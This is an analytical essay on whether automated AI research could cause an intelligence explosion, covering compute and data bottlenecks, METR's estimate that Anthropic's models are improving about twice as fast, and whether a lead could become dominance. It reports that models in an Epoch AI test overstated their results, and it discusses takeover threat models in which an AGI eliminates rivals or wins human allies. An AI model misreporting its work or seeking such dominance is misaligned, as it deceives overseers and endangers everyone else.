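One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment in American manufacturing is 0.7. If the same figure applied to AI research, it would limit research to about six times its present speed. Even that speed wouldn't last, because ideas would keep getting harder to find.

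Forethought doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. They come from situations where the ratio of labour to equipment varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. The extra workers in those studies also weren't any smarter. In a small survey Forethought cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Forethought puts σ between about 0.83 and 1, a range in which a chip shortage would matter little at first but a lot later. It gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improvements alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year.

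*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate of σ for AI research. It uses staff numbers, wages and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over that time, and σ measures how strongly companies responded by using more computing per employee. The estimate is 2.58, meaning that a 1 percent fall in the relative price of computing went with about 2.6 percent more computing per employee. With σ that high, a limited supply of chips would not prevent acceleration, which again depends only on whether $r$ is above 1.

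Whitfill and Wu then tried counting experiments instead of chips. If a useful experiment has to be a hundredth of the size of the largest training run, a tenfold increase in the largest run means each experiment needs ten times as much computing. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to staff, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as they would if they couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest possible value. If σ is zero, AI researchers can't produce an explosion without more experiments unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this exception implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

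So the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. The data can't settle this. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the split between research and training. It came from a report that OpenAI used a third as much computing for research as for training in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments, although the two may define "research" differently.

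The favourable estimate of σ is also uncertain. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices another way. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, although it is now below 1. The difference might not matter much, since with equal weights a σ of 0.89 still allows progress to become up to about 300 times as fast.

Forethought makes a good case that progress in algorithms doesn't depend on frontier-sized experiments. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer experiments of that size. If those experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it didn't. This is strong evidence against a σ of zero, but weaker evidence against a σ of, say, 0.7, because the number of researchers was growing at the same time. Chan and colleagues add that researchers can already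 predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that AI might find better ways to make these predictions.

A shortage of chips could also limit what a company gains from a discovery. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithms for the main training run became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. AI researchers might therefore invent a better training method that their company doesn't have enough chips to benefit from. But researchers may have found so many methods that need many chips only because companies kept buying chips. If the supply stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that don't need more chips.

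### Data and slow tests

Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Companies also pay experts to write examples of good work, but those examples can't be better than the best human work.

The main substitute for scarce data is practice on tasks that a computer can check. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that also write their own problems. In one, called Absolute Zero, the model sets itself reasoning tasks and runs code to check its answers. In another, R-Zero, a "challenger" sets problems for a "solver", and both improve through training. This kind of practice requires more chips instead of more data, at least in programming and mathematics.

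Learning by practice works much less well in biology. An AI can propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but someone has to test them on cells, then on animals and patients. Better judgement would reduce the number of tests but wouldn't make the cells grow faster. Models can also get worse with practice if they have no reliable outside check. Liu and colleagues report that models asked to correct their own answers sometimes replace good ones with bad ones, and that errors from unreliable feedback can build up over repeated rounds.

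AI research falls in between, because small experiments give quick answers but some benefits appear only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter to the wider economy. The feedback loop they describe needs only narrow capabilities. A company's models could therefore improve faster and faster at code and mathematics but slowly at medicine or management, which would be an intelligence explosion that stopped short of superintelligence.

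A narrow explosion could still spread to other fields. The AI might discover how to learn from very few examples, which would help most in fields where data is scarce.

Gains from self-improvement could also run out early. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one of them, even making that one free would only halve the total. Similarly, if a program already uses half of what its chips can do, making it perfectly efficient would only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever it is good at and progress then slows until it gets better at the rest.

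### Tasks that AI can't do

The same arithmetic applies to work. If people still have to do a tenth of the research, it can go at most ten times as fast, and then only if AI does the rest instantly. If AI does its share only ten times as fast as people do, a 100-hour project takes 19 hours and the speed-up is about five. In general, if AI does a fraction $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast, the project speeds up by:

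$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

With a very fast AI, automating half the work of research doubles its speed, automating 90 percent makes it 10 times as fast, and automating 99 percent makes it 100 times as fast. Going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies the speed by 10, as much as all the automation before it. The limit set by tasks AI can't yet do is a common reason to expect a gradual takeoff, but it could also make a takeoff more sudden. A few hard tasks could hold research back for years, and most of the acceleration would then come when AI learned to do them.

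The limit also rises as more of the research is automated. If the share of research that only people can do halves every year, the maximum speed doubles every year. This helps to explain why *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

Their model covers several kinds of research and has two feedback loops. In the first, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, as when better chips help software researchers. In the second, economic growth funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. The infinity is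 a product of the equations, but the simulation shows that a feedback loop too weak to keep accelerating by itself could do so with a small contribution from the rest of the economy.

It doesn't show that automation will advance fast enough. Chan and colleagues point out that there is no good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the others.

### Waiting for training runs

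The largest training runs can take three months or more. Each step of a run adjusts the weights left by the step before, so a company can't do all the steps at once. Any improvement that needs a new main training run therefore takes at least as long as that run.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) extends the point from training runs to research as a whole. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. The standard growth equation leaves out this constraint, so it allows progress to become arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers.

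Trammell adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which rises as people or AIs find better ways to divide and coordinate the work. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the equation's predictions still hold. If it rises somewhat more slowly, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation can speed up progress but not keep accelerating it.

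A large number of AI agents can probably work usefully on one research problem at once, because new copies need no training period and can share code and experimental records directly. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have been slower to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He suggests giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time, to see when extra agents stop helping. This would test the limit much more directly than extrapolating from human staff numbers.

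Companies can improve a model without starting from scratch. They can train a finished one further on new tasks, or improve the software around it, such as its tools and its memory of earlier work. More efficient training can also shorten a run. If a new method needs a third of the computing, a three-month run could produce an equally good model in one month. A company that wants the best possible model will probably still train for the full three months to get a better one, but in a race to complete more rounds of improvement it might choose the shorter run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far any of these methods could go.

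### Acceleration before full automation

Much of the case for a takeoff lasting years comes from *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023). Many earlier arguments compared a world where people do AI research with one where AGI does it. Davidson modelled the period in between, when AI does 20 percent of the work, then 40, then 70.

The model measures AI progress in *effective compute*, the computing used in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that training an AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training an AI that could profitably do 20 percent of intellectual work, weighted by its economic value, with less than a year of engineering. As AI crosses this gap, it takes over more of the research on chips and software, so both improve faster. Investors also see how much AI can earn, and they pay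 for larger training runs. The next AI automates more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

Crossing the gap takes almost six years if effective compute grows fivefold a year, and two years if it grows a hundredfold a year. Davidson considered growth of more than fivefold likely and a hundredfold possible. His central guess of about three years implies growth of roughly 22-fold a year. He defined takeoff as the time from 20 percent of tasks to all of them, so it mostly comes before AGI. Leaving aside sudden breakthroughs, he gave about a 15 percent chance that takeoff would last less than a year and a 60 percent chance that it would last less than five years.

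Davidson once took seriously the objection that the last 10 percent of tasks would delay takeoff. He came to think that an AI able to do 90 percent would speed up research and attract so much investment that AI would soon be able to do the rest. The tenfold limit doesn't contradict this, because research at even a few times its present speed would get to the remaining tasks sooner. His argument for a longer takeoff is that AI may be far better suited to some tasks than to others. Computers have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades, but that didn't mean they would soon be able to do everything else.

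The model also implies that, if the difficulty of building AGI stays the same, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner, because useful AI arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research. In Davidson's simulations, a takeoff two years shorter went with AGI arriving three years later.

The 2023 model assumed a σ of about 0.67, which allows progress to become at most four times as fast in the table above. Forethought now puts σ much closer to 1. Researchers also began to study what software could achieve without new chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden concluded that AI progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as before and might be more than 10 times as fast, but wouldn't be 30 times as fast without a major new approach to AI.

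Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop is already strong enough for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any more people or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests. Doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the index by about 4.5 points. If $r$ is 1, producing the next doubling just as quickly takes twice the research effort, so each point must increase research effort by about 15 percent.

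Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point added only about 9 percent. To meet the threshold, the 16 points would have had to make research about ten times as productive.

The true figure is probably below 9 percent, because engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and their work is only part of research. But 9 percent is an average, and the latest points probably added more than the first. The threshold is also uncertain. It would be about 8 percent if $r$ were 1.9, the highest of the central estimates from the history of AI, and about 31 percent if $r$ were 0.5. So the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself in mid-2026, but this calculation doesn't show how close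 it was.

### What more chips would buy

Once AI does the research, chips run both the researchers and their experiments. A company with ten times as many chips as a rival, and equally good software, can run ten times as many of each, whatever σ is. But σ affects whether the rival can catch up by having better software. Better software gives the rival more AI researchers per chip, which helps a lot if thought can replace experiments but very little if it can't. A strict compute bottleneck would therefore slow everyone down but make the company with the most chips harder to overtake.

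The owner could also use AI to get more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance of sustaining acceleration at about 50 percent for the software loop alone, about 65 percent for a loop in which AI designs better chips, and about 80 percent for one in which AI helps to produce more of them. The two chip loops are slower, and local opposition can slow them further. Such opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

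Training AI on tasks with checkable answers favours a company with more computing power, because it can generate more problems and more attempts. That advantage doesn't extend to slow real-world tests, such as a drug trial that takes two years whoever runs it. Where progress depends on such tests, a company with its own laboratories may gain more than one with a larger data centre. Tasks that AI can't do also hold back every company, though a company that employs the best people for those tasks is held back less.

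Of the four limits, training time affects rivals most equally. A company with twice as many chips can do two large training runs at once, but it can't finish a single run in half the time if the steps have to happen in order.

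## How far AI now speeds up AI research

AI companies already use their models to build the next ones, so researchers can now observe the feedback loop as well as study it through equations. Three quantities are easy to confuse: the share of the work that AI does, how fast models improve, and how much research AI can do without people. In late 2026, AI's share of the work was large and rising quickly. At Anthropic, which let outside researchers examine its records, models were improving about twice as fast as before. AI working by itself was still bad at inventing new methods.

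### The share of the work

Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. A broader measure is the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. At Anthropic, this share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

OpenAI and Google describe a similar change without giving percentages. OpenAI says practically all parts of the company use AI, and agents help train, evaluate and secure its future models. Google says its staff use AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or thinking up research ideas.

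None of this shows how much faster the research goes. If an engineer spends half of a five-day week writing code, and AI does 80 percent of that coding instantly and without mistakes, the engineer saves two days. Five days' work then takes three, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. The real gain would be smaller, because someone has to check the code. AI also does work that nobody would have paid a person to do, which raises its share of the work without saving anyone time.

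In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as much code per day to the company's software as they had before AI wrote much of their code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines without measuring their quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that under standard economic assumptions, even an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone more than doubled what each researcher gets done. For example, suppose coding and the rest of the job matter equally, and output is the square root of one multiplied by the square root of the other. Eight times the code then makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive. But Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase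 in code is fourfold, and the researcher is only twice as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

Workers' own estimates don't settle the question either. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times. Even the lower figures may be too high. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster.

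AI tools have improved since then, and METR's later experiments pointed to a speed-up. But the experiment had become hard to run by then, because it needs programmers to do some of their tasks without AI. METR (2026) found that 30 to 50 percent of the programmers were holding back tasks they didn't want to do that way. The tasks that AI helps with most were therefore missing, so METR thinks its estimate of the speed-up is probably too low.

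### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal records of test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They saw the scores of unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

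Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues used. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to a comment in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), the faster pace is about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier pace about 15.

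The interval understates the uncertainty because it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models or the way the index turns test results into points. Points on such an index have no natural size, so someone has to decide how much harder the hardest tasks are than the easy ones. METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions about this, and Brinsa reports that most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

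When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make the comparison misleading. So 1.9 is a reasonable central figure for Anthropic, but not for the whole industry.

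It also matters whether progress sped up for good or jumped once. Anthropic's 2026 Mythos models scored far above their predecessors. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at that point, with the old pace before and after. The unreleased models make this harder to believe because they continue the steeper line. But dprkay found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well.

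### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 about 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI. It called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

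If 80 percent is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in METR's main estimate. Without AI, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes its progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Because some of the speedup has other causes, progress can reach twice its old pace even if AI hasn't doubled it. This helps explain Anthropic's own risk report from August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but hadn't yet doubled its speed.

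The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests a different cause. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. These models learn to work through a problem before replying by practising on problems with checkable answers. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so perhaps the company got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

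This explanation fits the timing well and is compatible with METR's view of late 2025, but the two differ about 2026. The scores should follow a straight, steeper line if reasoning training raised the pace once, or if AI's help was growing just fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Nobody can distinguish these two possibilities from the scores alone, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit.

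### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic's reason was that this material could help other developers go faster, which is plausible, since competitors would benefit from a description of how a company doubled its pace. But the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR for much of the conclusion.

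Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points to METR's close ties to the industry and to the timing of its assessment, about two weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. One person who worked on the assessment had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review that person's work.

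Anthropic's public statements in August were more cautious than its private ones, which is hard to explain as an effort to look fast before selling shares. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the risk report, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and thought exceeding it was plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup in progress from one of the indicators in that version, and thought "roughly two" would have described this better than "less than two".

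A factor of two matters because it is part of the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets the threshold when its models improve at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

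METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. It also found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so a threshold of exactly two is difficult to apply, and a company could argue in good faith that it falls on either side.

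### What a doubling implies about researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Better models come from more training compute and better software, and AI researchers can speed up only the software part, at least at first. If software accounts for a fraction $s$ of normal progress, and progress as a whole becomes $G$ times as fast while the growth of computing stays the same, software must improve faster by a factor of:

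$$S = 1 + \frac{G-1}{s}$$

For $G = 2$, software has to improve three times as fast as usual if it accounts for half of normal progress, and 2.5 times as fast if it accounts for two thirds. Cotra gives the same range.

Cotra assumes that researchers and experiments matter equally for software, so tripling the speed of software research without extra chips would take nine times as much labour. The table applies this to METR's different estimates, on the assumptions that software accounts for half to two thirds of normal progress and that all the acceleration came from extra research labour.

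| Pace of progress compared with before | Pace of software improvement | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.4 to 2.8 times | 5.5 to 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 3.9 to 4.8 times | 15 to 23 times |

Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to double the pace of progress, then raises the figure to perhaps 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and keeping the same pace after several months takes more help from AI. Cotra imagines each researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth more than having ten times the staff.

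Anthropic's employees give a similar number. Brinsa reports that in October, in informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, they estimated on average that the best internal model sped up their own work roughly 12-fold. METR gave these polls little weight. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The agreement between 10 and 12 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially since the table's range is 1.3 to 23.

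Under the strictest assumptions economists have considered, a shortage of chips would prevent extra researchers from ever making software progress more than a few times faster, and under the tightest limit it would not even double. If METR's main estimate is right and research labour caused most of the acceleration, software is already improving about two and a half times as fast as before, and the tightest limit is wrong. If a single discovery such as reasoning training caused the acceleration, that limit could still hold.

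### Research without human help

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could independently invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, neither having been exposed to that method before. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method.

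The models also overstated their results in their write-ups, which may be a bigger problem for the feedback loop than the low scores. A company that runs a million AI researchers can't check all their reports by hand. If the reports are exaggerated, the company has to repeat the experiments or risk building its next model on improvements that don't exist.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally done the work rejected both results. Two questions are too few to give a success rate, but they show that an agent can do all the engineering for a project without producing research that an expert accepts.

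Other results are more favourable. Chan and colleagues mention an AI system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. AI systems working on their own have also beaten human experts at an AI safety research problem, and in some situations AI predicts better than people which research ideas will work. Yet GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks, taken from OpenAI's own research, that experienced staff can finish in hours or days.

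METR found a similar mixture inside Anthropic. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". This is compatible with AI completing 26 percent of research and development work under high-level supervision, because people still decide what is worth doing. Most of a research project is ordinary work such as preparing data, writing code and working out why runs crash, and AI can take over much of this before it can produce good research ideas of its own.

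Public tests may also lag behind what AI companies can do, because the companies use models they haven't released and can spend far more on each problem. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use their AIs with 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders do. A model that gets 15 percent of the way with thousands of dollars might get further with millions, but nobody outside the companies has tried it.

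### Gains on tasks that a computer can check

Many of the measured gains come from tasks with clear answers. METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers only well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that it's unclear how far this applies to more complex work. Passing an automatic check is also a lower standard than being useful. METR's *Notes* records that in March 2026 METR asked software project maintainers to judge AI-written changes that had passed all the tests in a well-known benchmark, and the maintainers would have rejected about half.

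Chan and colleagues reply that AI research is unusually easy to check. It happens on computers, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies know their own work better than any other. The feedback loop needs only the narrow skills of AI research, so it could start while AI was still mediocre at other work.

Anthropic's internal results partly support this reply. The company regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Claude also improved on tasks without such a simple score. Its success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose from 26 to 76 percent in the six months to May 2026.

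But Epoch AI's test also had a clear measure of success, and the models could run experiments to see how well each method worked. They still found none nearly as good as the human method. The training code, by contrast, already existed and could be improved piece by piece, with every small gain showing up at once. Inventing a new method may give no such signal until most of the idea is in place. So AI needs useful feedback along the way as well as a final result that can be checked, and some of the most valuable research may not provide that feedback.

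Some improvements don't need that kind of idea. If a company's researchers have more good ideas than they can test, AI that only writes code and runs experiments will speed them up considerably, as it did for the researcher who used to skip experiments. The gain will shrink once they have tested their backlog, unless AI has become better at suggesting what to try by then.

### Whether the gains are compounding

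AI is already improving AI in the sense that people build better models faster with it than they would without it. METR's lowest estimate, 1.1, would mean a small effect, but its main estimate, the growing share of the work done by AI, and the accounts of Anthropic's researchers all suggest a larger one. People still direct the work, so this isn't an AI redesigning itself.

It is much less clear whether each gain makes the next one come sooner. METR's figure of 1.9 compares the average pace in the year after October 2025 with the average before. Either a single jump in pace or a rise throughout the year could produce that figure.

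Cotra gives the best argument that AI's contribution is growing. She points out that because the human staff grows at about the old rate, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice its old speed. The share of research and development work that AI completes with little supervision also rose steeply during 2026. Anthropic's engineers put their productivity gain at about 4 times in an earlier estimate and 12 times in October, but two loose self-reports don't establish a reliable trend.

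AI's contribution to AI research can grow and still be too small for a loop that keeps accelerating without more people or chips, and Anthropic has been adding both. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the loop was probably too weak for this in mid-2026. They estimated that a model 16 points above their starting point would need to raise productivity about tenfold, and that each further point raises the requirement by about 15 percent. A twelvefold gain may therefore not be enough if it comes from a more capable model.

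Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. The forecasts of a very short takeoff that followed METR's assessment depend on the acceleration compounding, which nobody has yet measured.

Another year of scores would help show whether late 2025 brought a single step up or the gains are compounding. Anthropic's index should rise by about 29 points in the year to October 2027 if it was a single step, and by clearly more if the gains are compounding. The scores may not clearly distinguish the two, because Anthropic's models already get nearly everything right on many of the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

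## Whether a lead would become sole dominance

By METR's main estimate, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before for a year. Competitors still kept up well enough that Google took first place on a leading index in late October 2026, so faster research doesn't automatically produce a runaway leader. But faster research makes each month of a head start worth more, and if it becomes fast enough, a lead that looks small today could become enormous.

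### What four months are worth

Suppose one company is four months ahead of another, and the efficiency of AI software triples every year. Four months is a third of a year and the cube root of 3 is about 1.4, so the leader gets 1.4 times as much work out of each chip. Now suppose both companies progress ten times as fast and the follower is still four months behind. Those four months contain 40 months of ordinary progress, and the leader is 39 times ahead. In general, the gap $G$ is:

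$$G = 3^{m\tau}$$

Here $m$ is the speed of progress as a multiple of today's, and $\tau$ is the head start in years. The table gives the gap for three head starts, each plausible for a different competitor in 2026.

| Pace of progress | Three weeks ahead | Four months ahead | Eight months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1.07 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |
| Twice today's | 1.13 times | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
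| 5 times today's | 1.4 times | 6.2 times | 39 times |
| 10 times today's | 1.9 times | 39 times | 1,500 times |

Ord thinks self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely because it widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

The follower in this calculation does everything the leader does, but later, like the second car in Kokotajlo's comparison. For the first four months, only the leader has AI good enough to speed up its research tenfold. Then the follower reaches the same point, and the gap stops growing at 39. If the follower never speeds up, perhaps because it can't get enough chips, the gap passes 1,000 after another four months.

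A follower could also shorten the delay. To stay within a factor of 1.4 of a leader progressing at ten times today's pace, it would have to be no more than 12 days behind. Its own AI could help it copy faster, but the follower couldn't fit a three-month training run into 12 days. It could perhaps steal the finished model in that time.

The leader may also hit a limit first. Suppose efficiency can't rise more than 1,000-fold from where the acceleration began. The leader reaches that limit in seven and a half months, and the follower catches up four months later. Before then, the leader is at least ten times ahead for more than six months. Whether such a lead is decisive depends on what the leader can do in that time.

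A 39-fold advantage in software gives the leader 39 times as much AI labour on the same number of chips, so a rival with 39 times the chips would cancel it out. A decisive strategic advantage also has to hold against everyone else combined. Suppose the leader owns a tenth of the world's AI chips, and everyone else is four months behind in software. At today's pace of software progress, the leader has about 16 percent as much AI labour as the rest of the world combined, but at ten times that pace it has more than four times as much.

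Even that labour has to produce results, and some take longer than others. AI can break into computers or trade shares almost at once, but missiles still have to be built in factories and new drugs still have to go through trials.

### Bostrom's case for a single winner

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the speed of takeoff largely determines how many projects go through it at once. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it together and learn from one another. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if takeoff lasted months or a few years. According to a blog summary of the book's fifth chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), a machine that became strongly superintelligent months before any other might have time to deal with its potential rivals and set up a *singleton*,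 a single power that nobody can challenge.

*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of this chapter, included an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano pointed out that even that gain would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

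AI companies have since become much larger than the team in this example. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year. A company starting with that revenue would need only about a 150-fold gain to reach the same $10 trillion.

One participant objected that a project wouldn't need to produce most of the world's output. It could concentrate on defeating armies, or steal what others produced. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to production than to war, which also takes a lot of people and equipment. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to steal the world's. But he agreed that a very fast change could be decisive, especially if it surprised people. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01 percent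 of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent.

The participants also argued about the Spanish conquests, in which a few hundred Spaniards under Cortés and Pizarro conquered two empires of millions. Sceptics said that the Spaniards had brought diseases that killed their opponents, and that many local people had joined them. Kokotajlo answered that an AGI would find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between humans.

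The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is a better example of a lead that did not become dominance. It lasted four years, and the United States did not use it to take over the world. One participant doubted that it could have, since the Soviet Union had survived losing a large part of its territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Another thought an AI that cared less about the risk of losing might take a gamble that the American government would not.

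KatjaGrace pointed out that until a system does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast. This applies well to AI companies today.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson had argued against a single winner in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, six years before Bostrom's book came out. He imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools are unusually good for improving one another. The company keeps its main improvements secret until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

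Hanson thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use such tools.

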